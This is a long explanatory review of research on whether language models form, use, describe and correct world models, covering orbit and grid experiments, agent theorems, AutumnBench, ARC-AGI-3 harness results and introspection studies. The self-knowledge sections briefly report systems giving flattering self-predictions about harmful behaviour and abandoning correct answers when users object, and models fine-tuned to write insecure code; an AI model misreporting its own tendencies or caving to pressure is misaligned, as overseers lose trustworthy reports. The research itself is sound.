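This explains much of the original failure but doesn't overturn the conclusion that Vafa and colleagues drew from it. The network with the longer context predicted positions more accurately but had learned Kepler's model, so accurate prediction still didn't mean that a network had learned Newton's law. Liu and colleagues had to choose a context length that suited Newton's law, which they already knew.

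They also didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so nobody knows whether their Newtonian network would learn to predict forces from a few examples. They showed that the network represents the force, but didn't meet Li and colleagues' further criterion of showing, by altering the activations, that the network uses it. The representation also follows almost trivially from the task, since the formula above gives the acceleration from two inputs and a correct output. Their simulations were also simpler, because the sun's pull had the same strength in every system, while Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass tenfold. When the mass is unknown, two positions don't determine the next one, so a network would need a slightly longer context.

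### When training on many tasks produces a model

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask when training favours a model over a direct solution to each task. They assume that d hidden bits, each +1 or −1, determine all the data the network observes. A network has learned the world model if it recovers these bits, even if their order or signs differ. The training data alone don't determine whether it does, because many different functions fit them equally well. The outcome depends on which of these functions training produces, and Zhang and colleagues assume that it produces the simplest.

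Zhang and colleagues measure complexity by degree, the largest number of bits that a function multiplies together in any one term. For a single task, a direct solution is never more complex than one that first recovers the hidden bits. With many tasks, the network can recover the bits once and reuse them. They prove that this is simpler overall if the total reduction in degree across the tasks exceeds d², where d is the number of hidden bits. With ten hidden bits and a reduction of three degrees per task, 34 tasks are enough, since 34 × 3 = 102, which exceeds 10² = 100.

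If all possible tasks are equally common, every representation that keeps the necessary information is equally good on average. But if simple tasks are even slightly more common, the simplest overall solution recovers the hidden bits as the number of tasks grows. The proof requires a small share of tasks whose answer is itself one of the hidden bits, and such tasks are close to what Li and colleagues would call trivial. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they could often drop this requirement.

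They also prove a benefit under distribution shift. Suppose that no more than r of the hidden bits are ever −1 in training, but any combination can occur in use. For certain new tasks, the solution that uses the hidden bits has no error, while the simplest direct solution has a mean squared error above 1, which is worse than always answering 0 when the correct answers are +1 and −1. The benefit holds only if knowing the hidden bits makes the task much simpler. A model of what a picture contains may not help with a task such as predicting the brightness of one pixel.

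These results are consistent with the orbit experiment, because predicting positions is a narrow task, whereas Zhang and colleagues count predicting varied text as many tasks at once. The results don't show that large language models recover the hidden variables, since real training may not find the simplest solution. What a network learns also depends on its design. In small experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a transformer's internal functions with ones better suited to physics. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the new one more accurately predicted the motion of thrown and colliding objects whose speeds and sizes were outside the training range.

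### Agents that must encode a model

Other results start from what a system can do, whatever its design. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that is given goals of up to n steps, such as visiting one place and then another. They assume that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses actions for different goals can work out how its environment behaves.

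Their algorithm offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose a warehouse robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. The robot can aim for the door to open at most k times in ten pushes, or more than k times. A perfect agent chooses "more than" when k is 6 and "at most" when k is 7, so the door must open about seven times in ten. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the recovered value P̂ satisfies

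|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When the probability is 50%, the agent is perfect and the goals have 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. Even if the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the limit rises only to 0.14.

The limit is much less useful for rare events. If the bridge has a 1% chance of closing on a given day, the same perfect agent's choices reveal that probability only to within about 2 percentage points, so the agent might never have learned that the bridge can close.

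Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes everything and that its environment is finite, has probabilities that never change, and allows every state to be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment and to less general agents. The requirement that goals take several steps cannot be dropped, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without encoding any of the environment's probabilities.

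The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely on some goals, so it did not meet the assumption about δ. The algorithm still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals. The result is therefore less fragile than its assumptions suggest, at least in a very small environment.

Fixed probabilities also exclude distribution shift, which is the subject of Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem. They prove that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. To judge the patients' risks without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how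 those diseases cause symptoms.

This theorem has demanding conditions too. The agent must handle changes to every variable that matters and know which change has occurred, and its decisions must not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer changes will have learned only part of the causal model.

The theorems apply only to systems that are already good at many tasks, so they don't conflict with the results on orbits and Othello. They don't guarantee that a system with excellent scores on one task will have that broader ability, and the network that gave directions in Manhattan didn't have it.

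### Why an encoded model may be unavailable

Even a system that meets the conditions may be unable to use its model for everything. Richens and colleagues say they prove the existence of a model in the agent's behaviour, "not its specific use". Their algorithm extracts the model from outside by giving the agent many goals and comparing its choices. The proof does not show that the agent can extract the model itself.

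An engineer could, for example, join the 2,450 best routes in the delivery firm's table into a map of most of the streets on both sides of the river. The table therefore encodes much of a map, but a dispatcher who can only look up routes can't plan with it. The map would lack the more distant bridge, because no best route uses it. An agent that could reach every goal, including "cross by the other bridge", would have had to learn about that bridge.

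Fine-tuning has a similar weakness. A network can usually fit a hundred examples in several ways, and it may end up relying on whichever features are easiest to adjust, even if it also represents the true state. Lepori and colleagues describe a related gap for structure that a network learns from its context.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a warning light is on whenever the bridge is closed. An agent can reach all its ordinary goals by learning that the two go together. To cope when an electrical fault turns on the light while the bridge is open, the agent also needs to have learned that the closure turns on the light, and not the reverse.

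Li and colleagues suspect that researchers can at most hope to find local world models in general-purpose systems, meaning models that work only for some kinds of input. If so, a language model might correctly track the rooms and objects in a short adventure story but not use that representation when planning a delivery route.

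## Whether systems can use a model they have just formed

A network can also fail to use a model it formed while running. When Garg and colleagues tested networks on new slopes, each network only had to continue the kind of sequence it was reading, so it formed and used its estimate in the same task. Other researchers have since introduced a system to an unfamiliar world and then asked it a different kind of question about that world.

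### Words on a hidden grid

Lepori and colleagues published such a test in February 2026. They arranged 16 unrelated words on a 4-by-4 grid without showing it to the network. The network read a list of words generated by a random walk, which moved from each word to a neighbouring one. The words' ordinary meanings give no clue to where they are on the grid, but consecutive words in the list are always neighbours, so a long enough walk reveals the layout. The researchers also used a 5-by-5 grid and lines of 16 or 25 words. For the lines, the network read random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

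To find out whether the layout appears in the activations, Lepori and colleagues average the activations for each word over its recent occurrences. If hᵢ is the average for word i, they calculate

E = Σ over neighbours ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ over all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Suppose three words lie on a line and their activations are single numbers. If the activations along the line are 1, 2 and 3, E is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. If they are 1, 3 and 2, E is (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 1), or 0.83. A low E means neighbouring words have similar activations.

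In four open-weight language models, E generally fell as the walk got longer, and distances between activations came to match distances on the grid, so the networks had formed something like a map of it.

Lepori and colleagues then asked the networks for the next word of the walk and counted any neighbour of the last word as correct. In the immediate condition, the walk was at the start of the network's own reply, and the network continued it. In the delayed condition, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting markers came between it and the answer. The networks reliably named a neighbour in the immediate condition but struggled in the delayed one, and a longer walk didn't help. Yet the map in their activations was as good in the delayed condition as in the immediate one, if not slightly better.

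In a harder test, pairs of words after the walk illustrated a rule, such as "two steps down", and the network had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid and mostly lower on the larger one.

Even 40% is less impressive than it sounds. When the rule is one step down, the answer is always a neighbour of the given word, so a network can guess any word that it saw next to it. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a word after them. The word at the start has only one neighbour, so the guess is certain to be right, and the other 14 have two neighbours each. The expected accuracy is

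(1 + 14 × ½) / 15 = 53.3%

The same strategy gives 52.1% on the longer line, 33.3% on the 4-by-4 grid and 31.2% on the 5-by-5 grid.

When Lepori and colleagues gave the networks the coordinates of every word, accuracy rose substantially, and some networks exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. An inability to work out the rule therefore probably doesn't explain the earlier failures. The activations also reflected the grid less faithfully when the same words appeared in the example pairs than when they appeared in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert when researchers can decode it but the network doesn't use it for the task. A dispatch system with this fault could read a day of driving logs and predict the next street on a route, but be unable to name the street two blocks south.

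The four reasoning models tested (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did better than the smaller networks on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini systems performed almost perfectly when the map was written out, so they could apply the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the grader did not check whether they had put the words in the right places. Their main difficulty was therefore turning the walk into a map they could use.

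Written reasoning helped inconsistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when it had to keep its reasoning very short, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no written reasoning.

### Worked demonstrations from other worlds

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues reported that better prompts can partly close this gap. They insert worked demonstrations before the question, each with its own random walk, example pairs, question and correct answer. The words are names of fruit, arranged differently in every demonstration, so the network can't copy the answer. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used only three earlier rounds, all with the same arrangement of words.

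Demonstrations raised accuracy in all nine language models tested, and the gains gradually levelled off as the number of demonstrations approached 32. For the three Qwen3 models, accuracy rose even when the demonstrations used layouts of a different shape from the one in the question, such as a triangular grid or a grid whose opposite edges join.

Adding demonstrations did not improve the map itself. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe to judge from two words' activations whether the words are neighbours. Its score is the chance that it rates a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of non-neighbours, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a middle layer of the smallest Qwen3 network, the probe scored 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with sixteen.

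Adding demonstrations changed where the activations held the map. In the last layer, a probe trained on activations produced without demonstrations scored 0.66 on activations produced with sixteen, while a probe trained on the latter scored 0.74. On a scale where 1 means identical, the directions that carried the map overlapped by 0.19 between zero and sixteen demonstrations, and by 0.88 between sixteen and thirty-two. The words kept roughly the same positions relative to one another. Matsutani and colleagues think the map moves to where the network can read it more easily.

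To test whether the network uses the map, they erased the directions that carry it and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. Erasing anything can do some harm, so they also erased an equal amount in random directions. The smallest network gave these results on the 4-by-4 grid:

| Demonstrations | Fall after erasing the map | Fall after erasing random directions | Difference |
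|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 | −0.104 |
| 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 | +0.054 |

Without demonstrations, the map mattered less than random directions, as one would expect if it were inert, but with sixteen demonstrations it mattered more. Its importance relative to random directions increased in all 15 combinations of three networks and five layouts, and 12 of the increases were statistically significant.

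This is reasonable evidence that the map matters more to the answer, but not of a large effect. With demonstrations, erasing random directions did less harm in all 15 combinations, while erasing the map did more harm in only eight. Much of the change in the gap between them therefore came from the random erasures, although the harm from erasing the map did tend to grow when measured as a percentage drop in probability. The erasure was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe in the middle layer still scored about 0.68 with sixteen demonstrations.

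Matsutani and colleagues also warn that shortcuts explain part of the improvement. A 4-by-4 grid has eight pairs of words that are two steps apart in a given direction, and no word belongs to two of them. Six example pairs use twelve words and the question uses a thirteenth, leaving three. A network that learns from the demonstrations to choose an unused word will be right a third of the time without any map. The two-step test of Lepori and colleagues also gave six examples on this grid, so its 40% accuracy was not far above a third either.

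The Qwen3 networks did nearly as well when the walk in the question was shuffled, even though shuffling destroys most of the information about the layout. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that ruling out words accounts for a large part of the improvement, but not all of it. When the networks chose one of the three remaining words, they were right more often with demonstrations than without them, and more often than the one time in three expected from guessing.

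The results for closed systems, whose weights are not public, are more convincing. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus had to answer without written reasoning. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right, compared with the third that elimination alone would give on a 4-by-4 grid. Shuffling the walk clearly reduced the accuracy of all these systems, so they were using the layout. Nobody outside the companies can probe these systems' activations, so it is unknown whether their maps move in the same way.

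These results make the failure look less like a fixed limit of language models. But the demonstrations contain correct answers to the same kind of question, so someone must know in advance what the system will have to do. A dispatch agent that has just inferred a bridge closure from late trips won't usually have sixteen solved cases from other cities in its context. Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations also helped with choosing actions on websites, finding legal moves in Othello and solving the visual puzzles of two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. They scored the puzzles by the share of squares that were right, and copying the input would score more than 50%, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more solved puzzles.

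### Exploring without a goal

In the grid experiments, the researchers decide what the network sees, but an agent in an unfamiliar place has to decide what to try as well as learn from what it sees. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test both abilities with the AutumnBench benchmark.

A system first explores a small grid world without any goal or reward. It can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, and it decides when to stop. It knows what type of test will follow but not the details. Suppose the world contains a plant that grows by one square whenever water touches it. AutumnBench could then test the system in three ways:

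- **Prediction.** The system watches a recording with parts of the picture hidden, and chooses which of six options belongs in the final frame.
- **Change detection.** At some point a rule changes, so that water makes the plant shrink, for example. The system must report the first step at which this happens. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for a premature one.
- **Planning.** The system must bring part of the grid into a given state, such as a plant three squares high, without using the reset.

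Systems are given the goal only after they explore, so they can't succeed just by learning which actions earned a reward. The benchmark has 129 tasks, three in each of 43 worlds. In 17 of the worlds, the same action can have different results by chance.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five leading systems of 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a large Qwen3 model. People scored higher than the systems in every world and on every type of test. They came close to the maximum, while the systems frequently failed. Average scores rose steadily with spending on computation, from the cheapest system to the most expensive, in only 25 of the 43 worlds.

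The way Warrier and colleagues scored people exaggerates the gap. Online participants vary in how hard they try, so the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts. The AI systems are therefore compared with a capable, motivated participant. On a problem scored 0 or 1, five successes in twenty are enough for a perfect human score. Each AI system had only one attempt, so a system that succeeded a quarter of the time would score much lower than people with the same success rate.

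The differences in how people and systems explored may therefore be more informative than their scores. People reset every world at least once. Claude never reset 31 of the 43 worlds, while o3 failed to reset only three. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. On a measure of how closely the actions before and after a reset matched, people averaged 0.64 and the systems between 0.19 and 0.36.

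An experimenter isolates a cause by repeating the same actions with one change. For example, a person could reset the world and wait to find out whether water or time makes the plant grow. Resets and waiting made up about a quarter of the distinct actions people used, but less than 7% of those used by each system. In their written reasoning, the systems seemed to regard only clicks and key presses as informative. Warrier and colleagues point out that this is only an association, since they did not test whether making a system reset more often would improve its score.

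The systems also had trouble revising their beliefs. Sometimes a system noted that what it saw in a test contradicted a rule it had learned while exploring, but still based its answer on that rule. This is almost the opposite of the problem with the hidden grids, where networks formed a map but failed to use it. In the delivery firm, such an agent might write that trips over the river are running late and still plan the next trip over the closed bridge.

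### Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3

More recent systems have done far better on a similar benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which the organisation ARC Prize released in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

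When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, the best AI system scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Opus 5 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two setups use different harnesses, the software that connects a language model to the game and determines what it receives at each turn. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both. The standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the system saves. The provider adapter uses features the developer built for its own system. For Astra, it also preserves private reasoning from earlier turns and compacts long conversations to make room.

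ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the system reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The widely reported jump from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% compares scores from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for systems released within a few months of each other.

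### Where the model of the game is kept

Astra had the same weights and played the same games in both harnesses, so the gap must come from what it carried from one turn to the next. This suggests that much of its model of a game is in the context, including its own earlier reasoning, and that the weights supply the ability to form such a model. If the harness deletes the reasoning, Astra has to reconstruct the model from its notes. A system that had saved only a slope of 1.67, without the sums used to calculate it, would have similar difficulty updating the slope when a new point arrived.

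OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described this problem two months earlier. It reports that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own systems, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this result.

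Keeping the reasoning would also explain why the effort setting made so little difference in the adapter, because a system that remembers how a game works has less to figure out at each turn. But the adapter changes both reasoning and compaction, so ARC Prize's scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from each. OpenAI also trains its systems to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness puts Astra in an unfamiliar situation as well as taking information away. The gap therefore doesn't measure exactly how much of the model was missing from the notes.

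Those notes could still hold a lot of information. Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and the direction it faces. In another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to navigate, handle combat, track moving patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. It had built an explicit model and a way to test it, similar to what engineers had set up for board games in Code World Models. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the language model and its tools.

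Astra also seems to explore efficiently. At maximum effort in the provider adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This makes it doubtful that the poor exploration seen in AutumnBench is a lasting weakness of language models.

However, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test everything that AutumnBench does. A player only has to win, so a model that covers just the parts of a game needed for winning can earn a full score. The player doesn't have to predict a hidden part of the picture or notice that a rule has changed. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. Astra's score is strong evidence that a system can form a model of a new game and use it to play, but weaker evidence that it would revise the model when the world changed.

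Later scores are higher still. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The winning programs in that competition are open source and can run offline. Other developers' systems may also benefit from a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The 99.95% is self-reported, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's verified scores.

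Astra scored best with the provider adapter, but that setup makes its model of a game harder to inspect. In the standard harness, people can read the notes Astra carries from turn to turn. With the provider adapter, some of what it carries is private reasoning that even ARC Prize can't see, so people may have to ask Astra to describe its model of the game.

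## Whether systems can describe and correct their own models

A system's description of its own model is useful only if it is true of that system. Researchers test this through three abilities. A dispatch system might state a rule it has learned, such as that trips across the river take longer. It might predict its own behaviour, such as whether it would shorten an estimate if a customer insisted. And it might revise a belief together with its consequences, so that when it learns a bridge is closed, it changes the estimate for every trip across the river. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

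### Rules and habits learned from examples

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed that a language model can state a fact that none of its training examples contained. They gave five real cities invented names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and directions between these and well-known cities. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, so no single example was enough to locate a hidden city. After training on about 5,000 examples per hidden city, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, with no distances in the context and no written reasoning. It also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, a question that requires working out the country first.

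GPT-3.5 learned arithmetic functions in the same way. From individual results such as f(19) = 6, it could often write out the function's definition, in this case x divided by 3 and rounded down. It succeeded with x + 14 but struggled with functions that both multiply and add. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both systems attempted, so these scores are probably a poor guide to current systems.

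Language models can sometimes describe their trained habits too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways without describing the behaviour to them. A model trained to write insecure code could report that its code was insecure. Narrow fine-tuning can have broad side effects, so such reports could warn developers of unwanted changes.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same three settings with open-weight networks. They trained one network to prefer risky gambles to smaller guaranteed rewards, then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. All of its answers on the test set reflected the trained preference, compared with 85% in the insecure code setting, and 56% and 66% in two versions of a game in which the network tries to make a person say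 a secret word.

These results needed only a tiny change to one layer. If the layer's normal output for an input x is Wx, the changed layer computes

Wx + α(a · x)b

where a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts, a · x is a single number, and α sets the scale. The change can therefore only push the activations along one direction, b. A constant push, which researchers call a steering vector, worked about as well.

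This suggests a simple explanation for the accurate reports. A push that makes risk more attractive when the network chooses a gamble may also make "risk" a more likely answer when the network is asked about its preferences. The network would then describe itself correctly without inspecting itself. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the directions for gambling and insecure code were almost unrelated. Applying one network's direction to the other task produced accurate reports only 10% to 22% of the time, so there was no sign of a general ability to self-describe.

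### Correct definitions and wrong applications

A system that states a rule correctly may still misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages known as Potemkin villages.

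One argument is that a short exam can test whether people understand a concept because they misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concept.

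Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing a new example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misjudged whether given examples fitted the concept about 27.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this as an error score of 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.

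Another test measured whether the systems were consistent. Each produced an example, or a deliberate non-example, and later judged it in a separate query. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in about a third of cases and o3-mini's in fewer than 2%. Consistency did not guarantee correct use, since DeepSeek-R1 was inconsistent in only 2% of cases but failed 52% of the editing tasks.

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks, so the contrast with human understanding rests partly on their judgement that the failures differ from human ones. All the systems date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may fail less often. The gap between stating a rule and using it resembles the result of the hidden-grid experiments, where networks contained a map that they didn't use, except that here the systems had already put the unused knowledge into words.

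### Predicting one's own answers

People can learn a lot about a language model by watching its behavior, so a model can describe itself accurately without having any special access to itself. To test for such access, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. A typical question gave the opening "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of the model's continuation. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer was "u".

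They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on tens of thousands of such facts about its own answers, and GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new types of prompt, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse experiment, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2%, so the gap remained.

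Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another system, without telling it anything about its new behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. The researchers suggest that the network simulates itself by working out internally what it would answer, then identifies the property it was asked to predict.

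Self-simulation would also explain the failures. The networks predicted the length of a response, the main character of a story and the sentiment of a film review no better than if they had always given the most common answer. Such outputs are probably too long to simulate in one step. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway it. It scored 74.5% when predicting itself, while GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama.

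*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* raises the objection that two networks trained on different data may differ, so each is a better stand-in for itself than the other is. Testing the pair in both directions rules out the possibility that one network is more capable, but does not answer this objection. If self-simulation is the mechanism, the objection describes much of how it works. The network has an advantage because it is the system in question, but it learns only what people could find out by giving it the prompt.

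### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI systems

Developers would most like self-reports about behaviour that is hard to test, such as lying under pressure or misusing a tool. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar ran a broad test of such self-reports, with twelve entries from six laboratories and nine evaluations. In one evaluation, they measured, for each exam subject, how often each system abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then correlated these rates with several kinds of prediction. A correlation of 1 means the predictions follow the rates perfectly, and 0 means not at all.

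| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the system's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other systems' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
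| Other systems' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A system's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general. They were also more flattering about harmful behaviour, with predicted rates 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the system itself.

Self-knowledge can't help much if all systems behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know about an individual system as

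1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the system. The share was about 4% for a test of ability, where most systems found the same subjects hard, and reached about 97% in tests of whether agents follow a company's policies.

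The policy tests are therefore the most informative about self-knowledge. In the two tests, answers about the system itself had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for answers about agents in general. Other systems' answers about themselves did just as well, at 0.24 and 0.21, so the higher correlations don't show self-knowledge. The systems also saw only the opening of each long interaction, which makes prediction hard for anyone.

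The newer systems Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were better than smaller systems at predicting AI assistants in general, but not noticeably better at identifying their own tendencies. Fine-tuning a system on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the system's behaviour, so the system was partly describing how it had behaved before.

Training on more varied evidence seems to help more. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

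Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The predictions improved on new cases, on conversations from another source, and on a separate test in which the models predicted whether removing a hint would change an answer. The researchers don't claim that the improvement comes from introspection, since a system can learn general facts about what influences it, as an outsider could. But outsiders can't yet avoid the problem by reading the activations. An AI agent making the same kind of prediction about another system did no better with any of three tools for interpreting activations than with the transcript alone.

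### Reports of injected concepts

To test whether reports depend on internal states, a researcher can change those states and see whether the reports change too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic in work that first appeared in 2025. For a concept such as dust, he recorded the activations after a request to talk about dust and subtracted the average for other words:

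v = h(dust) − average h(other words)

He then told the system that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added a multiple of v to them, and asked whether it detected anything. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the system reported the thought before mentioning the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

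In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that answer, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its judgement must therefore have depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

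Others have reproduced the detection result in open-weight networks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 replication in a Qwen network, and Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment in two of the largest open networks. But Lederman and Mahowald found that the networks' guesses were conceptually unrelated to the injected concepts. They think the networks detect that something is odd without detecting what it is, and that correct guesses occur because injecting a concept makes a network more likely to talk about it. Lindsey's rule about timing addresses this explanation for detecting an injection, but not for naming the concept.

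The detection may be less specific than it appears. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials in which the prompt said that the system was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left unchanged. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could choose only between an injection and nothing unusual, they often reported an injection on these trials. When they could also report a manipulated prompt, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They couldn't test the Claude version that Lindsey used, which might do better.

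They also argue that even perfect detection would not prove introspection, since a simple rule that reports tampering whenever the activations exceed some size could be just as accurate. This matters less for reliability, because operators could use a simple alarm if it worked. But an alarm that misses four injections in five would be of little use, and its performance depends heavily on the surrounding wording. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection improved detection in one Qwen network but cut a Llama network's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

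### One new employer and its consequences

To correct a model, a system has to change both a belief and what follows from it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. Suppose a network is trained on the sentence "Maria's employer is Nordlys". Training raises P(Nordlys | Maria), the probability of the firm's name given Maria's, but the loss on that sentence doesn't directly reward a higher P(Maria | Nordlys). The network may therefore be able to name Maria's employer but not anyone who works for Nordlys.

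The reversal curse has exceptions. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on functions only in the forward direction, and it could then invert them. They suggest that the model had already learned to invert simple functions, whereas nothing in its earlier training connects two unfamiliar names.

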